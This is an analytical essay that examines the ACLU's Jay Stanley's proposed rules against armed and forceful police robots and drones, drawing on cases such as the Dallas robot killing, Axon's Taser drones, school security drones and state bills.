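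- how often such scenarios happen, and how dangerous they are
- how well the technology would work, and what it would cost
- what bad side effects it might have
- whether a less invasive alternative would do just as well

Dallas shows that the answers to these questions don't all favour a ban. The situation was extremely dangerous, and the robot did what police wanted. It was also cheap, because the department already owned the machine. Cost is a stronger objection to a new purchase, such as Honolulu's $150,000 robot dog, which police there used for taking temperatures at a homeless camp. Whether Dallas police had a milder alternative is still in dispute. Stanley's case therefore depends on the remaining questions, about frequency and side effects.

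His figures are roughly right. His estimate that police kill around a thousand people a year matches the Washington Post's count of fatal shootings. His claim that over 98 percent of shootings lead to no criminal charges seems to come from Mapping Police Violence, a database of people killed by police by any means, so the figure is about deaths rather than shootings. His statement that police are three times more likely to kill Black people than white people probably comes from the same project. In San Francisco the ratio was 9.7 between 2013 and 2021, according to the AFSC writers. All of these numbers come from policing without armed robots. They are a reason to distrust police with a new weapon, but they don't measure how much additional force it would cause.

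American police killed more than ten thousand people in a decade, one of them with a robot. This is weak evidence that emergencies justifying an armed robot are very rare, because police may have passed up chances to use one and the figure covers only robots that kill.

Axon, the company that makes the Taser, has published a very different estimate. Using the Washington Post's data, it concluded that police could probably have used a less-lethal drone instead of deadly force in 57 percent of fatal shootings. It estimated that a longer-range handheld Taser might prevent about 40 percent, and the two together up to 72 percent. The Markup asked about the analysis while reporting *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, but Axon shared no information about it.

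The estimate is highly suspect because Axon hopes to sell these weapons, many shootings are over before a drone could arrive, and a count of fatal shootings leaves out the new uses of force that drones would bring. Still, even if the true share were a tenth of what Axon claims, drones could prevent more than fifty deaths a year. Stanley's pyramid leaves out this large benefit. He asks how often a robot would be needed to stop a killer, but the better argument for armed robots is that they might replace some of the thousand killings by police. The evidence from Chicago's Tasers is only a partial answer to that argument.

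### Company promises

In 2021, Stanley compared the possibility of arming robots to a "forbidden fruit", and in 2022 he added that it would keep tempting police "unless it is made illegal". He thought promises by police and manufacturers would not be enough. The actions of three companies since then offer a partial test of that view.

Boston Dynamics, which makes the best-known robot dog, Spot, forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does. Stanley praised this policy, and in October 2022 the company joined several other manufacturers in condemning guns on robots. But the company can penalize a customer only after the customer has broken the terms, and someone might already have died by then. The policy also doesn't bind competitors such as Ghost Robotics, which had already built a robot with a rifle and marketed it to the military.

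Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, planned to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Boston Dynamics' Spot robots without taking competing bids, according to Popa (2026), in *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs*. Cox (2026), in *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots*, gave the agency's stated purpose as "officer safety". By late September, ICE had a contract to use the robots for searching dangerous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border, as Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*. Robots make most sense for this kind of job, which doesn't require a weapon. If ICE wanted to arm them, the main obstacle would be the manufacturer, which would have to be willing to cut off a federal agency.

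Axon's case is more worrying. In 2022 a majority of its ethics board recommended against even a pilot study of Taser drones, after more than a year of work on the idea. A few weeks later, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced it was developing the drones to stop mass shooters, a use the board had never considered. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. It still promises never to build lethal drones. But by April 2023 it was again writing about "less-lethal robotic payloads", and that September it told The Markup that it was continuing to explore the concept, though it had nothing for sale.

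Skydio's principles of July 2020 state, "We will not put weapons on our drones", and the page was still online in June 2026, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). By then the US Army had dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone. In an interview with The Verge, *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn't draw red lines* (2026), Bry said that some employees had wanted to stop the Army's experiments but that he didn't think it was "our place to decide". He argued that soldiers answer to elected leaders, and that a ban in a company's terms of service would restrain only responsible customers, because terrorists and enemy armies would ignore it.

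None of this was about police, and his second argument wouldn't apply to them anyway. Police departments are the sort of customer that follows a contract, so a manufacturer's ban could restrain them. His first argument does apply. If elected officials rather than engineers should decide who may arm a drone, then those officials need to pass a law about it, which Stanley would like. Ryan Calo, a robotics law professor who had been on Axon's ethics board, made much the same point to The Markup, saying that ethics is good, but "law needs to be a backstop".

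In November 2026 Axon invested $1.2 billion in Skydio (Page, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). Axon, which has wanted to put Tasers on drones since at least 2022, now has a large stake in one of the main suppliers of drones to American police. In a state without a ban, the two companies could legally combine their products, and their past promises are a poor guide to whether they will.

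Stanley is right that the promises are weak, but he goes too far in suggesting that only a law can keep robots unarmed. Most of the restraint so far has come from public opposition and from police themselves. Oakland's police gave up their plan for armed robots within a week, and after Dallas, police departments declined the armed robots that some companies offered them, according to The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots*. Laws aren't permanent either. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their decision in seven days, and a later board could reverse it again. A law does, however, force police to ask for permission in public before they arm a robot.

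### Forbidding the justified case

One objection to a ban is that it would also forbid the killing that Stanley was willing to accept in 2016. Brown, the Dallas chief, told CNN that "we saved lives by making this decision" and that his critics weren't on the ground. If he was right, a ban would have forced officers to either risk their lives in that hallway or wait and hope. In 2022, Stanley says that this situation is rare but doesn't say what officers should do in it.

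Stanley could reply that a rule must be judged by all its consequences, so an exception that saves a few lives in emergencies may cause more deaths through misuse. This argument is reasonable and probably the one he has in mind. But it works only if police can't be trusted to limit the exception to emergencies, which depends on how the exception is designed.

San Francisco's proposal required approval from any one of three senior officers. The AFSC writers called this a "perfunctory check", because it specified who could order a killing but left the police to decide when. The Dallas case supports their criticism, since the chief himself had asked for the plan and a rule requiring his approval would have changed nothing. However, the approval requirement would seriously hinder the overuse that Stanley predicts. Tasers spread because ordinary patrol officers carried them and could fire them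 without asking anyone. An officer who has to call a deputy chief is much less likely to use a robot for convenience.

A stricter system is possible. In January 2023 the former members of Axon's ethics board published recommendations for Taser drones, including minimum standards of accuracy and safety, approval by local lawmakers, written department policies, and a human decision for every use of force. They had opposed Axon's plan and shared many of Stanley's fears, including that remote operators would use force more often. Their rules would at least involve people outside the police, although lawmakers would approve the weapon in advance, not each use of it.

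Stanley's most recent writing suggests why he would still refuse an emergency exception. In *Police Promise That Drone Use Will be Narrow; Be Skeptical*, posted on 30 October 2026, he disputed Bry's description of police drone use as "extremely narrow and precise". He cited routine patrols, flights over protests and rallies, and gaps in the logs where police should record a flight's purpose, according to The Dispute Index's *Skydio CEO's police-drone claims challenged by ACLU's Jay Stanley* (2026). DroneXL's editor reports seeing New York police drones hover over the "No Kings" protests for hours, landing only for new batteries. The post is about surveillance, but an emergency exception for weapons would also depend on assurances that use will be narrow.

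The comparison is limited, because police risk almost nothing by sending up a camera, while killing someone with a robot brings intense scrutiny. An exception for deadly force might well stay narrow with outside oversight, and Stanley hasn't shown that his 2016 rule was a mistake. He has a stronger case for banning Tasers and pepper spray on robots, because police would find it easier to treat their use as routine. But these weapons might also replace some shootings, so banning them could lead to the most deaths if he is wrong about how police would use them.

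## What Stanley's rules would forbid and allow

In December 2022, Stanley proposed four rules that he wanted communities to put into law. The first is the ban on robot force. The other three mostly concern unarmed robots, which he expects police to use even where arming them is illegal.

### The four rules

1. No weapons or force. Police may not fit a robot, including a drone, with any weapon "designed or intended for use against people". They also may not use a robot for force of any kind against people, "including pushing, nudging, or pressing them". They may keep bomb-disposal robots of the kind they already own.
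2. No entry to private property without a warrant. A ground robot may go only where an officer would have a legal right to be, because of a warrant or "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency that lets police act without one. Police also need a warrant for robot surveillance whenever they would need one for electronic surveillance.
3. No use without community permission. A city council or other elected body must approve the robots first, under the ACLU's model law, Community Control Over Police Surveillance.
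4. Transparency. Police must tell the public about their robots, submit to audits and track whether the machines work, as the ACLU already recommended for drones.

Stanley thinks the courts will probably impose the second rule under the Fourth Amendment anyway, but he doesn't want legislators to wait for them. The rule's entry clause mentions only ground robots. The ACLU's separate standard for drones, in *Domestic Drones*, would let police fly one only with a warrant, in an emergency, or on specific grounds they can state.

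Under the third rule, Stanley suggests that councils list the uses they permit. If the list blocks a sensible use that nobody foresaw, police can ask the council to allow it. The Policing Project, a New York University centre that drafts rules for police, makes the same recommendation in *Accountability*.

The fourth rule can conflict with privacy. The ACLU recommends that drones not record on the way to an emergency, because they would film everyone below. Isaacs and colleagues would rather have police record the whole flight and delete the footage later, because recording might deter misuse and the footage would be evidence if the drone hit someone. Their approach seems better for a machine that could injure people.

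### Why he would regulate unarmed robots

Stanley expects robots to become so useful elsewhere that police won't do without them. But he thinks a police robot is different from one in a factory or a home, because officers have power over the people they meet and the robot extends that power. He also expects mission creep, in which a tool that officials approved for one purpose spreads to others. He points out that police promote robot dogs for hostage standoffs, but Honolulu's police sent theirs to homeless camps.

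New York's experience supports Stanley's prediction that the machines will spread. Public opposition ended a $94,000 contract for a robot dog in 2021, but the police signed a new contract worth an estimated $750,000 in 2023, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

Drones have spread much faster. From 2018 to April 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted 976 of the waivers that agencies need to send automated drones to emergency calls, and it granted more than that in the next ten months, according to Techdirt's *drone as first responder*. San Francisco's police flew drones about 350 times in 2024 and more than 3,500 times in the first five months of 2026, according to Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*. Lipton and Hussain say that the range of uses has grown too. The increase in flights alone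 doesn't prove mission creep, since police could be doing the same approved job more often.

### Hard cases for the force rule

In the ACLU's 2021 post on robot dogs, Stanley saw "nothing wrong", viewed narrowly, with using a robot to send food to hostages, though he thought a community might have better uses for the money. Under the 2022 rules, the police would need the council's approval in advance. A hostage-taking would presumably count as an emergency, so the robot could enter without a warrant.

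He also explicitly allows bomb-disposal robots, because they "are not designed to interact with humans". But the Dallas police killed Johnson with one. The exemption must therefore cover the machine but not every use of it. Although Stanley doesn't spell this out, attaching a bomb to the robot to kill someone would still break the rule, because a ban that permitted the Dallas method would be pointless.

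Stanley's rules are less clear about explosives aimed at buildings, as in the two Maine standoffs. A charge meant for a wall is not a weapon "intended for use against people", so the wording seems to allow it, despite the danger to anyone inside. Stanley doesn't discuss this use.

He doesn't appear to have commented on the Sacramento drone either, which took a knife from a man's hand with a magnet. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (Officer.com News, 2026) describes it as part of a SWAT operation. The rule seems to apply even though a magnet isn't a weapon and the drone may never have touched the man, because it covers force of any kind and Stanley's general position is that robots should not "control" people. American tort law usually treats snatching something from a person's hand as a battery. Isaacs and colleagues likewise discuss a similar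 case under use of force, in which Los Angeles County deputies used a robot to disarm a barricaded man in 2016.

Read literally, the rule forbids what the Sacramento deputies did with the drone. This is a bad result because the drone hurt nobody and the alternative was probably for officers to approach an armed man. Stanley could make an exception for taking away a weapon without touching the person. However, he presumably included even a nudge to avoid arguments about how much force is too much, and any exception would restart them. His suggested list of permitted uses might also have stopped the deputies, since they improvised the device and no council would have thought to include it.

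Most recently, Stanley (2026) has written about intimidation. *Drones for Intimidation* describes reports from Minneapolis during a surge of federal immigration agents. One activist woke to find a drone outside her second-storey bedroom window. Another resident saw one hovering twenty feet above a house where people gave out groceries to those hiding from ICE. Observers in a different city told the ACLU that a drone had flown low in front of people's faces after a protest. Nobody has established who flew these drones. The Minneapolis and state police said the ones in Minneapolis weren't theirs, and the Department of Homeland Security wouldn't comment. Stanley admits the uncertainty but thinks it looks like federal agencies trying to frighten people.

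Stanley says drones should "never" be used for surveillance of peaceful protesters, "let alone intimidation". He relies on the limits he proposed in *Curbs Needed on Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings* (2024) rather than calling hovering a use of force. Under those limits, police could not use drones to intimidate protesters, and could film them only where there was criminal behaviour. In 2022 he also treated the "show of force", the use of military-style equipment to frighten people, as a separate danger from weapons, but none of the four rules mentions it.

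The force rule would therefore cover a drone that bumps into a protester but probably not one that hovers. It might cover a very large hovering machine, though, because the wind from its rotors would push people. Stanley recalls that in June 2020 a military helicopter flew so low over protesters near the White House that its wind could snap tree limbs.

A council could restrict hovering by leaving crowd control off its list of permitted uses. That limit would bind the city's police but not ICE, because a city has no power to regulate a federal agency. If Stanley is right about who flew the Minneapolis drones, his rules would have done almost nothing to protect the people there.

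### Machines that police don't operate

Stanley wrote his rules for police robots, so they leave out much, including the school drones run by the company Campus Guardian Angel. According to Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, the company's own pilots fly the drones from a control room in Austin, Texas. When a teacher presses an alarm, the pilots launch drones from boxes in the school's hallways and try to reach the attacker within fifteen seconds. The drones make a piercing noise, fire pepper balls and ram the attacker.

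Eight schools in Florida and Georgia agreed to test the system, and each state approved about $550,000 for it. The first, Deltona High School in Florida, planned to install 39 drones in time for the 2026–27 school year. In late August, Education Week still described the states as testing the drones, but it isn't clear how many of the schools have a working system. As of May, no drone had been used against a real school shooter, and no such case seems to have been reported since.

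The force rule would forbid these drones if police flew them. As written, it doesn't apply to company pilots. But the pilots pass information to police during an attack, and if officers began giving them orders, the drones would in effect be police robots.

Stanley doesn't seem to have written about the company. The closest he comes is in *Autonomous Drone Patrols Start to Become a Thing* (Stanley, 2025), where he said it often makes sense to let everyone except police use a technology because of the power police have, but he was talking about cameras.

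His overuse argument applies only partly here. The pilots take no personal risk, but they launch the drones only after an alarm and don't patrol or make arrests. The practical objections are more serious. Michael Dorn, a school-safety consultant, told Blad that gunmen move quickly and that several teachers often press their alarms at once, which makes the attacker hard to locate. The drones also can't get through closed doors. EFF adds that an attacker who shoots at a drone may hit students fleeing behind it.

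### Autonomy

None of the four rules mentions autonomy, though Stanley had raised it before. In 2016 he called force by fully autonomous police robots "an entirely separate issue" that the country was "far from ready to contemplate", and in 2021 he called armed autonomous robots the "ultimate nightmare". His objection is easier to understand if we separate how a robot moves, how it aims and who decides to use force.

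Stanley does not object in principle to robots that steer themselves. His 2025 post was about Titan Protection, a security company with FAA permission to fly patrol drones over business properties such as car dealerships. The drones follow a set route and return to their docks by themselves, but a human pilot must oversee each flight. Stanley thought this was far from his nightmare scenario, partly because the drones stayed over private property, but he feared police would want to do the same.

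Stanley opposes routine aerial patrols by police, whether a person or a machine is flying. New York's police patrols, which human pilots fly, alarmed him too. Autonomy makes the problem worse because it makes patrols cheap. A department could send up a swarm of drones that take turns flying and recharge themselves, with hardly any staff. He applies the same reasoning to the use of force.

Aiming is harder to classify. Stanley predicted in 2016 that robots would come to aim weapons "without fine-tuned control by humans", and gave this as a reason for strict limits. He didn't say whether such a robot would still count as remote-controlled. Isaacs and colleagues describe autonomy as a scale. At the low end, a person steers every movement. Next, the robot helps with part of a task, then does all of it under supervision, and at the high end it pursues a goal that someone has set. A weapon that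 tracks a target chosen by an officer is somewhere in the middle. It might hit fewer bystanders, which would address one of Stanley's complaints about remote force. But if the software also suggested the target, the officer might approve it without much thought.

Stanley's "separate issue" is the decision to use force. His 2022 ban settles it without defining autonomy, because no robot may use force regardless of who or what decides. This is an advantage over his 2016 exception, which would have needed another rule about how much software could do. The ban doesn't settle what an unarmed robot may decide, such as whom to follow or report. Stanley worried about such decisions in 2021 because AI can be biased or inaccurate, but under the 2022 rules they depend on whether a council thinks to ask about them.

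Isaacs and colleagues call autonomous police weapons a "non-starter" and give a legal reason that Stanley doesn't. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, people can't win damages from an officer unless the officer violated a right that was already clearly established, which usually means a court had ruled on nearly identical facts. The first victims of a new kind of weapon would have no such ruling to cite.

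### State bills and rival proposals

Massachusetts may have come closest to a law like the one Stanley wants. Its House of Representatives passed a ban on armed robots by 155 votes to one on 20 May 2026, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The bill was with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means in mid-July, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, and it doesn't appear to have moved since. The ACLU of Massachusetts helped develop an earlier version with legislators and Boston Dynamics. There is no evidence that Stanley influenced this bill or any others below.

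Press and legal summaries make the police exemption sound broader than it is. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that police could use armed robots against "imminent threats", and the law firm Mintz (2026) described the exemption similarly. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* lets police use armed robots only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and to test and train for such work. Police could blow open a wall, as in Maine, but probably couldn't repeat the Dallas killing.

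In some ways the bill is tougher than Stanley's rules. It applies to private citizens and companies, and a first offence carries at least eighteen months in jail. It would probably outlaw the Campus Guardian Angel drones in Massachusetts, because it counts chemical irritants as weapons and has no waiver for school security. It also bars everyone, including police, from using a robot to restrain or criminally harass a person. The harassment ban might cover a drone that keeps returning to one activist's window, but probably not one above a crowd, since criminal harassment in Massachusetts requires a pattern of acts aimed at a specific person.

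The bill is much weaker on unarmed robots. Its warrant and reporting rules cover only robots that carry a weapon or a device for disabling bombs, so they wouldn't apply to a robot dog with a camera. Police wouldn't need a council's approval for any robot, and the bill doesn't forbid using an unarmed one to push people.

California's legislature passed AB 2681, a ban with no exception for police, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) quotes his explanation that police "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" against armed people behind barricades. The magazine remarks that his explanation matched the police lobby's argument almost word for word.

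It is still a good argument, and a hard one for Stanley to answer. Police in Albuquerque ended the 2014 motel standoff this way, and the man came out alive. Stanley's first rule would forbid the tactic, so officers would have to deliver the gas themselves or try something more dangerous. His main fears about less-lethal weapons concern riots and routine use against uncooperative people, not standoffs with barricaded gunmen. An exception for those standoffs alone would barely weaken his argument, provided police kept to it.

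In New York, one bill is weaker than Stanley's rules and another is stricter. According to Popular Science, the weaker bill, the Responsible Robotics Act (S3133), would ban civilians from using armed robots, with penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Police could still use them on explosives, or to destroy property when they see an imminent threat to life, but would have to disclose each use and get a warrant where the law normally requires one. The stricter bill, S3049, would bar police from using armed robots, unarmed robots that might injure someone, and any robot for surveillance. Stanley would let a council approve some surveillance. S3049 has been in committee since January 2026, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025).

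Senator Jim Justice's office announced a 2026 bill that would move in the opposite direction, creating an FAA pilot programme for police drones with "non-lethal devices" for emergencies such as active shootings and hostage-takings.

EFF's proposals are the closest to Stanley's first rule. EFF proposed a similar ban, and in June 2026 it also urged cities and states not to buy armed machines. Several states restrict weapons on police drones, and Isaacs and colleagues point to a 2018 federal law against arming drones. Guariglia (2026) therefore overstated the problem in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, writing for EFF that people across the country were realising that no laws protect them from armed police robots. The federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone with a "dangerous weapon" without FAA permission, so an armed police drone isn't automatically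 legal in a state without a ban. But a Taser or pepper spray may not count as a dangerous weapon, and the law doesn't cover ground robots.

The Policing Project offers a template for regulation in *Police Robots*. Isaacs and colleagues, who work with the project, see "a strong case" for never arming police robots, but they also set out conditions for places that do it anyway:

- police must make strong efforts to calm the situation first, since the operator is in no danger
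- lawmakers might allow robot force only where it replaces deadly force with something milder
- the weapon stays locked until a supervisor approves its use
- an independent body publicly reviews every use of force

The Policing Project's reason for having a fallback is also an argument against relying on a ban alone. Suppose police obey a ban during a massacre and the public later learns that an armed robot could have saved many people. Lawmakers might rush to repeal the ban and leave nothing in its place. Stanley hasn't said what rules he would want in a city that rejects his ban, and such a city would do better to start from the Policing Project's conditions.
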